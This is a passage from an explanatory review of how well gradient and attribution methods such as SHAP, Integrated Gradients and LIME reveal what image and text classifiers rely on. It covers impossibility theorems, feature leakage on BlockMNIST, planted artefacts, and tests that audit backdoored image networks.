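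Sufficiency and comprehensiveness were close to zero for every method, so neither score singled out the plain gradient. Kamp and colleagues take this as a limitation of the scores when a model has failed to learn its task. The scores may also have been correct. If removing any one token hardly changes the output, no token is important, but a ranking must still put one first, and small quirks of the method or of the network's starting weights can determine which one.

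In a second experiment, Kamp and colleagues trained networks to detect statements about cause and effect. They built texts from three sentences of the same kind and used all six possible orders, so if one sentence contained the strongest signal, it would appear equally often in first, second and last place. The explanations for BERT slightly favoured the last sentence, especially in texts without causal statements.

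BERT itself may rely more on the end of a text, in which case an explanation that leans towards the end would be faithful. Differences between methods applied to the same network give more reason to suspect the methods. On causal texts classified by ModernBERT, the importance scores from a version of SHAP were 0.11 away from an even spread across positions, while LIME's were only 0.01 away. Part of that gap could be because the two methods define importance differently. But if a method favours one position, it will understate the importance of words elsewhere that the network uses, and this can happen to a visible word as easily as to a pattern that nobody can see.

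## Do input gradients and attribution scores point to what a classifier uses?

Masking and scrambling tests can miss a pattern that an explanation omits, so some researchers have examined the scores themselves, using algebra and artificial images in which they know where the signal is. A class score can have a gradient of zero at the only input that decides the class. On two standard photograph collections, new networks learned the classes better from small sets of pixels with the lowest gradients than from equally small sets with the highest. Integrated Gradients and SHAP can give an input the same score in two models even when raising that input would raise one model's output and lower the other's. Researchers can answer some questions correctly with gradients and scores, but those questions are often narrower than the question of what the classifier uses.

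### Adding the same function to every logit

The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same function g(x) of the input to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. But it also adds the gradient of g to the gradient of each logit. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, concluded that a classifier's logit gradients can take any form without any change in how it classifies.

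Suppose a two-class network has the logits (3x₁, 0). Subtracting 3x₁ from both gives a second network with the logits (0, −3x₁). Both networks give the first class a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−3x₁)), so they agree on every input. But the gradient of the first logit with respect to x₁ is 3 in the first network and 0 in the second. A gradient map for the first class would show that x₁ has no influence in the second network, even though x₁ is the only input that affects the prediction.

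SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and SHAP also give x₁ a score of zero when applied to this logit. That score is correct because the logit has the same value for every input, but it is a mistake to treat the logit as the network's decision.

Adding the same function to every logit can also make an unused input look important. If a classifier's two logits are 3x₁ + 10x₂ and 10x₂, the gradient of the first is (3, 10), which makes x₂ look more than three times as important as x₁. But the softmax probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits, which is 3x₁, so x₂ has no effect on them.

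Simonyan and colleagues preferred logits because the probability of "dog" can rise solely because the logit for "cat" falls. The second network can choose the first class only when the other class's logit falls, since the first class's logit is constant. Explaining why the network chose the first class therefore requires knowing what lowered the other logit.

### Comparing the classes

The simplest fix is to take the gradient of the difference between two logits. In the example, this gradient is 3 for both networks, and the useless x₂ gets 0. With more than two classes, someone has to choose which other class to compare with, and the reasons for "dog rather than cat" may differ from those for "dog rather than lorry".

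The gradient of the log-probability avoids this choice by comparing the class with a weighted average of all classes:

∇log pᵢ = ∇fᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ∇fⱼ

Here fⱼ is the logit of class j and pⱼ is its probability. At x₁ = 0.5, the first network gives 3 − 0.818 × 3, and the second gives 0 − 0.182 × (−3). Both equal about 0.55, so the shared function no longer affects the result.

But this gradient shrinks as the network becomes more confident. At x₁ = 3, the probability is 0.9999 and the gradient is 0.0004, although x₁ still decides the class. Srinivas and Fleuret warn that random effects of training can easily dominate a gradient this small.

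The log-probability gradient also describes only the effect of tiny changes to the input. Adding 0.001 × sin(10,000x) to the usual training loss, the negative log-probability of the correct class, changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change its gradient by as much as 10. Two networks with almost the same loss on every input can therefore have very different gradient maps. Unlike the shared function, the sine term is a real difference between the networks, and the gradient reflects it correctly, but the difference is too small to matter to most people who want an explanation.

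### Why gradient maps look meaningful

Logit gradients often trace the object in a photograph, which is puzzling if they can take any form. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a trained network's logits partly describe what images in each class look like. Raising e to the power of the "dog" logit gives a positive number for every possible image. After rescaling, these numbers form a probability density, which is high for images that the network implicitly treats as typical of dogs. The logit gradient then shows which changes would make the image more typical of its class.

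A map of the logit gradient can highlight realistic details that play no part in the decision. In the example with the logits (3x₁ + 10x₂, 10x₂), x₂ affects how typical an image is of either class but not which class the network chooses. Feature visualisations that raise a single logit have the same problem, because raising it favours images with a high density.

To test the idea, Srinivas and Fleuret trained four versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. One had ordinary training. Two had an extra training term that made the implied density fit the photographs better or worse, and the fourth had a penalty on large gradients. They then synthesised images by raising the logits and measured how often a separately trained classifier recognised the intended class:

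| Training | Accuracy on photographs | Synthesised images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Worse density fit | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| Better density fit | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Penalty on large gradients | 76.6% | 80.1% |

The gradient maps looked clearest for the last two networks and noisiest for the one with the worse density fit. Yet the network with the noisiest maps classified photographs more accurately than the one with the better fit, so a readable map is not a sign that a network classifies well.

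The researchers also used the maps to choose the least important pixels, replaced them with the average colour of the image, and measured accuracy. In one version, they used all four sets of maps to explain the same ordinary network. The maps from the networks with clear gradients did better than the ordinary network's own maps.

Srinivas and Fleuret take this as evidence that a better density fit improves explanations. The clearer maps might indeed reveal features that the networks share. But most networks can recognise an object without its background, so a map that marks the background as unimportant would also score well here, whichever network it came from. A deletion test can therefore easily give a high score to a map that describes the photographs rather than the network.

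Srinivas and Fleuret advise against explanations based on logit gradients. They also recommend that deletion tests measure changes in probability or accuracy rather than in a logit, because a change in a logit may also reflect only the shared function.

### Do large gradients mark informative pixels?

The algebra shows that gradients could point to the wrong pixels, but ordinary training might still produce gradients that point to the right ones. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested this on trained networks in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* Gradient maps rely on what they called assumption (A), that inputs with larger gradient magnitudes matter more to the model's prediction than inputs with smaller ones.

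Their test, DiffROAR, is a variant of the retraining test ROAR and works as follows:

1. Train a network and rank the pixels in each image by the magnitude of their gradients.
2. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top k% of pixels and another that keeps only the bottom k%. Set all other pixels to zero.
3. Train a new network on each copy, and test it on images masked in the same way.
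4. Subtract the accuracy for the bottom pixels from the accuracy for the top pixels.

A positive result supports the assumption. A random ranking scores zero on average, and a negative result means the lowest-ranked pixels were more informative than the highest-ranked ones.

Shah and colleagues used four image collections: SVHN (photographs of house numbers), Fashion MNIST (items of clothing), CIFAR-10, and ImageNet-10 (80,000 ImageNet photographs in ten groups). They trained networks with two hidden layers on the first two collections and the convolutional networks ResNet-50 and ResNet-18 on the others. They varied k from 5 to 100% and averaged the results over five runs. They also tested robust models, which were adversarially trained to resist small worst-case changes.

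| Dataset | Standard models | Robust models |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Positive for every k below 100% | Positive, and 10 to 30 points higher at k = 10% |
| Fashion MNIST | About zero for most k | Positive |
| CIFAR-10 | Negative for k below 40% | Positive |
| ImageNet-10 | Negative for k below 40% | Positive |

For one robust model on SVHN, the top 5% of pixels gave accuracy about 40 points higher than the bottom 5%. Shah and colleagues also tested three other convolutional designs. At k = 20%, the standard models scored about −5, 2 and 1 points, while robust models scored about 15. Training against larger changes raised the scores further on all four datasets.

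Shah and colleagues ruled out several possible explanations for the failure of the standard models. The shared function in the logits is not the cause, because gradients of the loss, which it does not affect, also scored below zero on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10 for k below 30%. Pixels were ranked by magnitude, so strongly negative ones did not fall to the bottom as they did in ROAR's signed ranking. Random starting weights do not explain the failure either, because the gradients after training were at least ten times larger than those before training and unrelated to them. Filling the masked pixels with noise instead of zeros made no difference on CIFAR-10.

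### A correct gradient can fail this test

DiffROAR shares ROAR's main weakness, which is that it measures how informative the pixels are to a new network rather than the original. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the test assumes both networks learn the same features. This assumption can fail when fragile features are involved.

In the two-input example, the robust classifier uses only the visible input x₁. The correct ranking of its inputs would score −13.6 points on DiffROAR, because a new network learns more from the fragile input x₂. For an ordinary classifier that relies mostly on x₂, the correct ranking would score +13.6 points.

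The experiments on photographs gave the opposite pattern, with high scores for robust models and low scores for standard models. This bias therefore cannot explain those results, and may even have reduced the gap between the two kinds of model. But because of the bias, a negative score does not prove that the gradient is unfaithful.

The test also fails when inputs are redundant. If every input predicts the label equally well, every ranking scores zero, even if the original network uses only one input.

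### A digit and a meaningless square

To avoid relying on retraining alone, Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, a set of images in which they knew which part identified the class. Each image has two 28 × 28 pixel blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains a square crossed by lines, which is the same for both classes. The digit is at the top in half of the images and at the bottom in the rest.

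Standard and robust models both classified 99.99% of the test images correctly. Their predictions almost never changed when Shah and colleagues blacked out the square, so the predictions depended on the digit. Yet the standard models' gradients highlighted both the square and the digit, while the robust models' gradients highlighted only the digit.

Shah and colleagues suspected that the standard models' gradients also highlight places where the signal appears in other images, which they call feature leakage. When the digit is at the top, the gradient would still highlight the bottom block because a digit there would matter. To test this, they made a second dataset, BlockMNIST-Top, in which the digit is always at the top. The gradients of standard models trained on this dataset highlighted the digit and not the square. The accuracy of these models fell from 100% to about 55% when the digit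 was at the bottom, so they had learned to use only the top block.

The effect also appeared with other pairs of digits and with all ten digits. On standard models trained on BlockMNIST, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, a method that covers small patches, and layer-wise relevance propagation also highlighted the square. In some images, layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the layers, highlighted only the square.

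A gradient that leaks can still be mathematically correct, because slightly brightening a pixel in the square may change the logit if the network has learned to detect parts of a digit there. But most people read a heat map as showing which parts of this image led to the answer, and for that purpose the square should be dark. Shah and colleagues say the effect seems natural in hindsight, but warn that people would misread the highlighted square as important.

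Leakage falsely highlights unused features. It can also lead people to miss features that the classifier uses if they look only at the brightest few per cent of pixels, because the false highlights displace them.

### What the theorem proves

Shah and colleagues also proved that leakage can occur in a simple network. Each example in their data consists of d blocks of numbers. One block in the first half contains the signal, a fixed pattern multiplied by the class (+1 or −1). All blocks contain a little noise, and those in the second half contain only noise.

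The theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, in the limit of infinitely many units. Earlier research had shown that if training such a network converges, it produces a max-margin classifier, which separates the two classes by the widest possible margin. Shah and colleagues proved that, when the noise is small enough, there is a max-margin classifier whose gradient, for every example, is equally large on every block in the first half and zero on the second half. The gradient therefore shows which blocks never matter, but not which of the other blocks contains the signal in a given example.

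A case with ten single-number blocks and no noise shows how this happens. An example of class +1 might be

(1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)

with the 1 anywhere in the first five places. A network can classify every example by adding up the first five inputs and checking the sign. The gradient of this sum is 1 at all five places, wherever the signal is. The max-margin classifier in the proof also depends on the data only through such a sum.

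Another network could sum ReLU(3xᵢ − 1) − ReLU(−3xᵢ − 1) over the first five inputs. It also classifies every example correctly, but its gradient in the example above is 3 at the first input and 0 everywhere else, because the other units are switched off. Shah and colleagues conjecture that adversarial training leads to a network of this kind, but could not prove it. When they trained networks with 10,000 hidden units on these data, the standard network had equal gradients at all five inputs, while the adversarially trained network's gradients highlighted only the signal.

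The theorem guarantees that at least one max-margin classifier has leaking gradients, but not that all of them do. It does not cover deep networks or natural photographs.

This simple kind of leakage also cannot explain the negative scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10. In the ten-input case, suppose we keep only the input with the largest gradient and break the five-way tie at random. We keep the signal one time in five and guess otherwise, so accuracy is 20% + 80% × ½ = 60%. Keeping only the lowest-ranked input gives 50%, so the DiffROAR score is +10 points, compared with +50 for a perfect ranking and zero for a random one. Either something else pushed the scores for photographs below zero, or leakage works differently there.

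### Equal scores for opposite behaviour

Integrated Gradients and SHAP avoid some problems of the plain gradient by comparing the input with a baseline. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) proves that this comparison has a drawback. The theorems apply to every attribution method that is both complete and linear. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output, which for SHAP is an average. For this argument, linearity means that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

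Bilodeau and colleagues argue that an explanation is well defined only once someone has stated what it is for. Their examples include a loan applicant who wants to know how income affects the predicted risk of default, and a developer who wants to know whether an image classifier relies on a watermark.

Take a model that computes a loan score by adding a function h of income to functions of the other inputs. Let the baseline income be 0 and the applicant's income be 1 on some rescaled measure. Linearity and completeness then force the score for income to be h(1) − h(0). The table shows four possible functions:

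| h(x) | Attribution score | Plain gradient at x = 1 | Change in output if income rises to 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | +0.2 |
| 3 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 0.5) | 1 | −1 | −0.2 |
| 2 ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 0.5) | 0 | −2 | −0.4 |

Income gets the same score for the first three functions, although a rise in income would help the applicant under the first, hurt them under the second and make no difference under the third. Income gets a score of zero for the fourth function, even though a rise in income would lower the output more than it would for any other function. A score of zero therefore does not show that a model ignores an input.

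These scores correctly measure how much the applicant's income adds to the output compared with the baseline income. The error comes from using them to predict how the output would change if the income changed.

### What "no better than random guessing" means

Suppose that someone looks at the attribution scores and then decides whether a rise in income would lower the loan score. The test's sensitivity is the probability of answering "yes" when this is true, and its specificity is the probability of answering "no" when it is false. Both are worst cases over all the models to which the test might be applied. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for complete and linear methods

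specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

This is because the score is 1 in the first two rows of the table, so any rule based on the score must answer "yes" with the same probability, q, in both. Its sensitivity is at most q because of the second row, and its specificity is at most 1 − q because of the first. Answering "yes" at random with probability q, without using the scores, would do just as well.

The result needs two conditions. First, the possible models must include functions that bend in suitable places, as even small ReLU networks can. Second, the baseline must lie at least partly outside the range that the question is about. In the table, the question is about incomes from 1 to 1.2, and the baseline is 0. The function can rise or fall between 0 and 1 by whatever amount gives the required total, so the total does not constrain the slope at 1.

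The limit describes a worst case, not how often real models behave this way. If nearly all loan models gave higher scores to higher incomes, a positive attribution would usually point in the right direction. But Bilodeau and colleagues conclude from experiments that the problem also affects neural networks trained on real data. This can happen without anyone designing a network to mislead, though research cited by Shah and colleagues shows that people can also deliberately build models so that standard explanations conceal which features the models use.

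The theorem is also relevant to the fast component that SmoothGrad hid earlier. In the model f = x₁ + 0.5 sin(50x₂), the sine has completed half a cycle and is back at zero when x₂ = 0.063. For an input with this value, Integrated Gradients from a baseline of zero gives x₂ a score of 0, and so does SHAP when the inputs are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1. Yet lowering x₂ by 0.031 would raise the output by 0.5. However, the magnitude of x₂'s SHAP score averages about 0.32 over many inputs, so someone who examined many SHAP explanations would notice that the model uses x₂.

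### What the theorems allow

The result does not apply to simple models. In a linear model, the slope is the same everywhere, so an input's score divided by its distance from the baseline is its exact weight. Bilodeau and colleagues also show that one can answer questions about very small changes with the plain gradient, which is not complete. The gradient gives the correct direction in all four cases in the table. It would fail for larger changes, since the gradient of 0.5 sin(50x₂) at zero is 25, but raising x₂ from 0 to 0.126 leaves the output where it started.

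A 2023 post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it*, concludes from results like these that explanation methods have guarantees in simple settings, where people hardly need them, but that any guarantee for a deep network with many inputs is too weak to be of much use. The post compares this with clustering algorithms, whose guarantees assumed clusters so distinct that anyone could see them.

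But one can still answer specific questions, even about a deep network. To find out how a higher income would change the output, one can raise the income in the input, leave everything else alone and run the model again. Repeating this with many values covers a range of incomes and other circumstances. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this simple approach can outperform SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

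Direct queries work only if somebody can name the feature and change it, as when a developer compares photographs with and without a watermark. They do not help with the unidentified patterns that Ilyas and colleagues say explanations hide. People who use an attribution map to choose which features to test may leave out the one that matters because its score is zero.

### Smoother models and correlated inputs

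The counterexamples may not depend on the sharp bends of ReLU networks. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) examines methods that are complete and linear, give a score of zero to inputs that a model ignores, and meet a smoothness condition. For sufficiently smooth models, the scores from any such method equal the gradient times the input, plus a remainder that is zero if the model is linear.

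The remainder can be larger in magnitude than the gradient times the input, even for a simple smooth function. For h(x) = 3x − 2x², with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the gradient at the input is −1, so the gradient times the input is also −1. The attribution score is h(1) − h(0) = 1, so the remainder is 2 and the score has the opposite sign from the gradient. The positive score would mislead anyone who wants to know the effect of a small increase in x, which lowers h.

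*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) similarly proves that some models that output a number rather than a class have unsatisfactory SHAP scores, even among infinitely differentiable models. Making a model smoother may reduce such failures in practice, but smoothness alone does not rule them out.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns a different problem, which arises when inputs are strongly correlated. It proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, where "complete" means that the ranking orders every pair of features, not that scores add up to a total. The proof needs only that equally good models can depend on different features (the Rashomon property).

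Suppose two inputs, a and b, are almost identical in the data. One training run produces a classifier that uses only a, and another produces an equally accurate one that uses only b. A faithful ranking puts a above b for the first classifier and b above a for the second, but a stable ranking must be the same for both. A ranking can therefore be both faithful and stable only if it leaves a and b unranked, which makes it incomplete. The proof is four lines long and has been verified in the proof assistant Lean.

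For a single fixed classifier, a ranking can be both faithful and complete. The contradiction arises when people expect the explanation to still hold after retraining. For that case, the paper proposes averaging scores over many trained models, which makes the scores more stable because their variance is inversely proportional to the number of models. In the example, a and b would each get about half of the credit. That split fairly describes what classifiers trained on these data tend to use, but it is wrong for the first classifier, which does not use b.

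## Do explanations reveal a feature that was planted in advance?

Shah and colleagues knew which part of each BlockMNIST image decided the class, so they could check explanations against it. Other researchers have run similar tests on photographs, X-rays and text by planting an artefact such as a watermark in the training data, checking that the model relies on it, and seeing whether explanations show it. Explanations do fairly well when the artefact is visible, sits in one place and appears in the image being explained. They do badly with blur and other diffuse changes, and some also highlight artefacts that the model ignores. The best-known discovery in a real classifier, a photographer's tag on pictures of horses, met all three conditions.

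### Making sure that the model uses the artefact

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) imagine a cancer centre that stamps the time on its X-rays. The other training images come from a general hospital with fewer cancer cases, so the stamp predicts cancer. Even an engineer who adds such stamps on purpose can't assume that the model uses them. The model might diagnose from the tumours instead, and an explanation that left out the stamp would then be correct.

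Zhou and colleagues solve this by making everything except the artefact less useful. With two classes, they proceed as follows:

1. Keep each image's label with probability r, and switch it otherwise.
2. Add the artefact to the images whose new label is positive.
3. Train a model on these images, and measure its accuracy on new images prepared in the same way.

A model that ignores the artefact has an expected accuracy of at most r or 1 − r, whichever is larger. If r is 0.5, the labels are random and the limit is 50%. Such a model would have less than one chance in 10⁴³ of classifying 95% of 200 test images correctly, so a model that does this well must be using the artefact.

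The correct map must also cover every place where an artefact, such as a watermark, could have appeared, because a model can answer "negative" when it sees none there. Zhou and colleagues found a different flaw in an earlier test, which paired dogs and birds with fixed backgrounds and assumed that a correct map would highlight only the background. Networks trained on those images could classify well from the animal alone, so the assumption was unsafe.

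Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, test the trained model instead of altering the labels. (Julius Adebayo also led the work on scrambling tests.) They take images without the artefact that the model assigns to other classes, add the artefact, and count how many switch to the class it accompanied in training. They consider a model to rely on the artefact if more than 85% switch, and to be normal if fewer than 10% switch for each artefact tested.

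This intervention proves that the model uses the artefact, but not that it uses nothing else. Suppose a model gives an image 5 points for a hospital tag and between −2 and 2 points for the bones, and answers "child" when the total is positive. Adding the tag then always produces that answer. But if the bones score 2 in a tagged image, they supply 2 of the 7 points, so a map that highlighted only the tag would be incomplete. Randomising the labels avoids this problem because the bones then no longer predict them.

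### Watermarks and blur in bird photographs

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks to tell pairs of similar bird species apart, using random labels and one of five artefacts for each network. The artefacts were a watermark, blurred edges, a dimmed centre, a stripe with altered colours, and a stripe of random pixels. For the 70 networks that exceeded 95% accuracy, they measured the share of each map's total score that fell inside the region where the artefact could appear, which should have been nearly 100%.

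SHAP came closest, placing an average of 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image. A random map would have placed 40% there, so SHAP got about halfway from random to correct. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and LIME did worse. The methods often highlighted a watermark when it was present but failed to show that its absence mattered, so they could mislead people about the reason for a negative answer.

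Zhou and colleagues also varied how visible the artefact was, such as by changing the size of the watermark's lettering. SHAP found larger watermarks more easily, but no other combination of method and artefact improved consistently as the artefact became more visible. They point out that this pattern is unhelpful, because people most need a method to find the artefacts they would overlook.

They then made the labels partly predictable from the birds. With r = 0.8, a model that saw only the birds could reach at most 80% accuracy. Shapley averaging gives a lower limit for the artefact's share of the credit in a perfect classifier. Adding the artefact first raises accuracy from 50% to 100%, and adding it after the birds raises accuracy from 80% to 100%. The average gain is 35 of the 50 points above chance, or 70%. As r increased, SHAP's scores for watermarks decreased in line with this calculation,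 but its scores for the other artefacts did not.

The same approach gave a worse result for text. Zhou and colleagues assigned random labels to beer reviews, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and "a" in those labeled negative. The model classified over 97% of reviews correctly, which it could do only by using the articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. Over 11 training runs, they received 10.3% on average.

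A person who reads the words highlighted by attention would not discover that only "a" and "the" matter, even if the attention weights can be defended. This network reads the text in both directions before it computes the weights, so information about "a" or "the" may have passed to neighbouring words.

### Hospital tags on X-rays

Adebayo and colleagues used X-rays of knees with arthritis, photographs of ten dog breeds, and X-rays of hands, which their networks sorted into five stages of development. They planted a small text tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background in the images. The tag on the hand X-rays was a hospital's initials, which they added to the images of children before puberty.

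For hand X-rays that contain the artefact, the table gives the structural similarity between each method's map and an ideal map that highlights only the artefact. Identical maps score 1. The researchers count 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity and anything above 0.75 as high.

| Method | Tag, model relies on it | Tag, model ignores it | Blur, model relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
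| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

All four methods found the tag to some extent and largely missed the blur. But their maps also resembled the ideal map when the model ignored the tag. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient's maps were more similar to the ideal map for models that did not rely on the tag (0.76) than for models that did (0.71). An earlier paper, *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019), also found that some methods are more likely than others to credit features that matter little to the model.

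On the hand X-rays, guided backpropagation scored highest both for detecting real reliance on the tag and for false alarms. This may be because its maps trace edges almost regardless of the classifier's weights, so they outline the tag's printed letters whether or not the classifier uses them.

The exact numbers are less reliable than the pattern. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) applied the same measure to maps of pure noise in a simple task and got 0.965, where a perfect map scores 1. Adebayo and colleagues had reported almost no similarity between random images, so the measure evidently depends on how researchers prepare the maps. Their appendix also lists much higher figures for the blur, 0.49 to 0.92, under a label they do not define.

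The ideal map for the blur is also questionable. It highlights the background, but a network might recognise a blurred background by its contrast with the sharp outline of the hand. A map that highlighted the outline would then be correct but score badly.

### Does it help to know what to look for?

Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely would not recommend) to 5 (definitely would). About half had trained a model before. Some participants saw explanations, while others saw only the classifier's predictions. The researchers warned one group about possible artefacts but not the other.

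Without a warning, no explanation method led people to reject the models that relied on an artefact. These models received a median rating of 3 with SmoothGrad and 4 with predictions alone. The warning did not change either median, but it helped people who used TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept defined by example images. They gave the faulty models a median rating of 2. The warning also lowered the median rating of normal models from 4 to 3, both with TCAV and with predictions alone. TCAV can test only the concepts that somebody thinks to define, so it cannot reveal an artefact that nobody suspects.

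An engineer who doesn't know about an artefact may have no images that contain it, so Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from faulty and normal models on clean images. They concluded that the maps would not alert anyone to the fault. But for models that relied on the hospital tag, the similarity between faulty and normal maps was only 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods, which is weak on the researchers' own scale. These maps differed, but maps from two normal models might differ just as much.

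Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, took this ordinary variation into account. They compared 24 altered networks with 12 normal ones that differed only in the random numbers used in training. For each altered network, they calculated

anomaly score = (average distance from its maps to the normal networks' maps) / (average distance between the normal networks' maps)

The distance estimates how different two pictures look to people. A method detects an altered network if the network's average score over 50 photographs is higher than every normal network's.

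All five methods detected at least nine of the ten networks with drastically altered training, such as heavy noise added to every photograph. The other 14 had subtler faults. Six had a backdoor, meaning that a small planted trigger made them give a wrong answer. Four had trained on photographs with the number of the class printed in a corner, three had never seen one of the classes, and one had trained on photographs with blurred faces. The table shows how many of these each method detected:

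| Method | Backdoor (6) | Printed number (4) | Missing class (3) | Blurred faces (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Caricatures | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the maps from guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM. A caricature is a feature visualisation that exaggerates what a layer responds to in a given photograph. Some of the counts depend on the distance measure. Guided backpropagation detected four of the backdoors, but with two other versions of the measure it detected one and five.

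Denain and Steinhardt meant the test to be easy. Real networks differ from one another in more than their random seeds, and half of the backdoors came from altering 30 to 50% of the training data. They therefore treat a failure as strong evidence that a method is not sensitive enough, and a success as weak evidence in its favour.

The 50 photographs contained no triggers. In a second test, Denain and Steinhardt compared 40 photographs with triggers to 40 without. The photograph with a trigger had the higher anomaly score at least 94% of the time for every attribution method, including Integrated Gradients, which had detected only one backdoored network on clean photographs. This is partly because the trigger changes the backdoored network's answer, so its map explains a different class from the normal networks' maps. Still, the difference between the two tests suggests that having the right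 image matters as much as having a good method.

Cardozo and colleagues, some of whom worked at the start-up Tenyks, objected that explanations may contain evidence of an artefact that people fail to see. Using simple images of shapes, they trained 100 networks that relied on an artefact and 100 that did not. They then trained another classifier to tell the two groups apart using their Integrated Gradients maps, and tested it on maps from networks it had not seen. Guessing would score 50%. The classifier scored 72 to 83% on one of the two image sets, depending on the artefact, and 99 to 100% on the other.

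On the second set, it scored at least 98% even for clean images from classes unrelated to the artefact. Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious sign in those maps that would alert a person. One of their artefacts was noise over the whole image, so the result is not limited to tags in a corner.

This is good evidence that a map can carry information about reliance on an artefact without making it readable. It does not solve the engineer's problem, though, because someone who could train the second classifier would already know what to look for. That classifier learned from 140 networks that the researchers had already labelled, and the faulty ones all relied on the same artefact that it later had to detect.

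### Guessing a hidden trigger

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 triggers in a network trained on ImageNet. Four were small patches, such as a smiley, pasted into photographs. Four were styles, such as wood grain, applied to the whole photograph. The other four were everyday objects, such as forks, that already appeared in some photographs, so the researchers changed only the labels. The network gave the planted answer for 92 to 98% of test images with the patches, 82 to 100% with the styles, and 31 to 43% with the everyday objects.

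They first tested 16 attribution methods on photographs containing the patches, measuring how well each map correlated with the patch's position. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time, consistently beat a simple edge detector. Five others, including LIME and the plain gradient, did slightly better than the edge detector on average. Denain and Steinhardt view the same results more favourably because most methods could roughly locate the patch. A map can roughly locate the patch but correlate less well with its position than the edge detector does if much of the map's score falls on other objects.

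Casper and colleagues then tested nine methods that create images from scratch to make the classifier give a chosen answer. These methods don't need photographs containing the trigger, so they could in principle reveal a trigger that nobody suspects. They showed the images to 1,000 people, who had to pick the real trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single method helped people choose correctly more than half of the time on average, and none worked for the style triggers.

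Two of the most successful methods build patches with an image generator, which imposes a prior favouring natural-looking results. This prior helps when the trigger is a strawberry or a fork. It would presumably hurt if the trigger looked like nothing in particular, the case that concerns Ilyas and colleagues. Casper and colleagues note that each method imposes its own prior and recommend using several together. People who saw the results of all nine methods did best overall, but not by a statistically significant margin.

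### The tag on the horse photographs

Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer. Hans had been reading the questioner's posture. Researchers now use the name "Clever Hans" for models that rely on shortcuts in the training data instead of the relevant features, according to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024).

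*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) described a classifier that recognised horses partly by a photographer's tag. Its training photographs came from PASCAL VOC, a public competition whose organisers had collected images from Flickr. Many of the horse pictures carried a copyright notice, and *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that neither the organisers nor the participants noticed it for years. A heat map made the notice obvious because the bright area lay over the text and not the horse.

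Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the finding by changing the images. When they removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, it classified the picture as a horse. This check matters because a map can highlight a tag even when the model does not use it, as the X-ray experiments later showed.

The case is a success for heat maps, and it shows that people can find an artefact without suspecting it in advance. But the test photographs contained the tag, so people had the right images to look at. The tag was also legible and separate from the horse, and it obviously should not have affected the classification. Adebayo and colleagues observe that most reported successes involve artefacts that somebody already knew about or suspected.

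Casper and colleagues made similar discoveries without heat maps. Their method, SNAFUE, creates patches that make the network give a chosen wrong answer, then searches a collection of natural images for ones that the network represents similarly. They found, for instance, that pictures of children can make the network mistake a tandem bicycle for a tricycle. To confirm such findings, they pasted the pictures into 50 photographs of the original class. For 963 of the 5,000 pairs of easily confused classes they tried, the best picture changed the answer to the intended one in at least half of the photographs.

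That intervention proves that the pasted picture matters, but not what in it matters. Pasting a photograph of a child transfers both the child's visible appearance and fine detail that people overlook. Casper and colleagues, citing Ilyas and colleagues, raise this problem for artificial patches, which may look like something familiar but affect the network through a hidden pattern.

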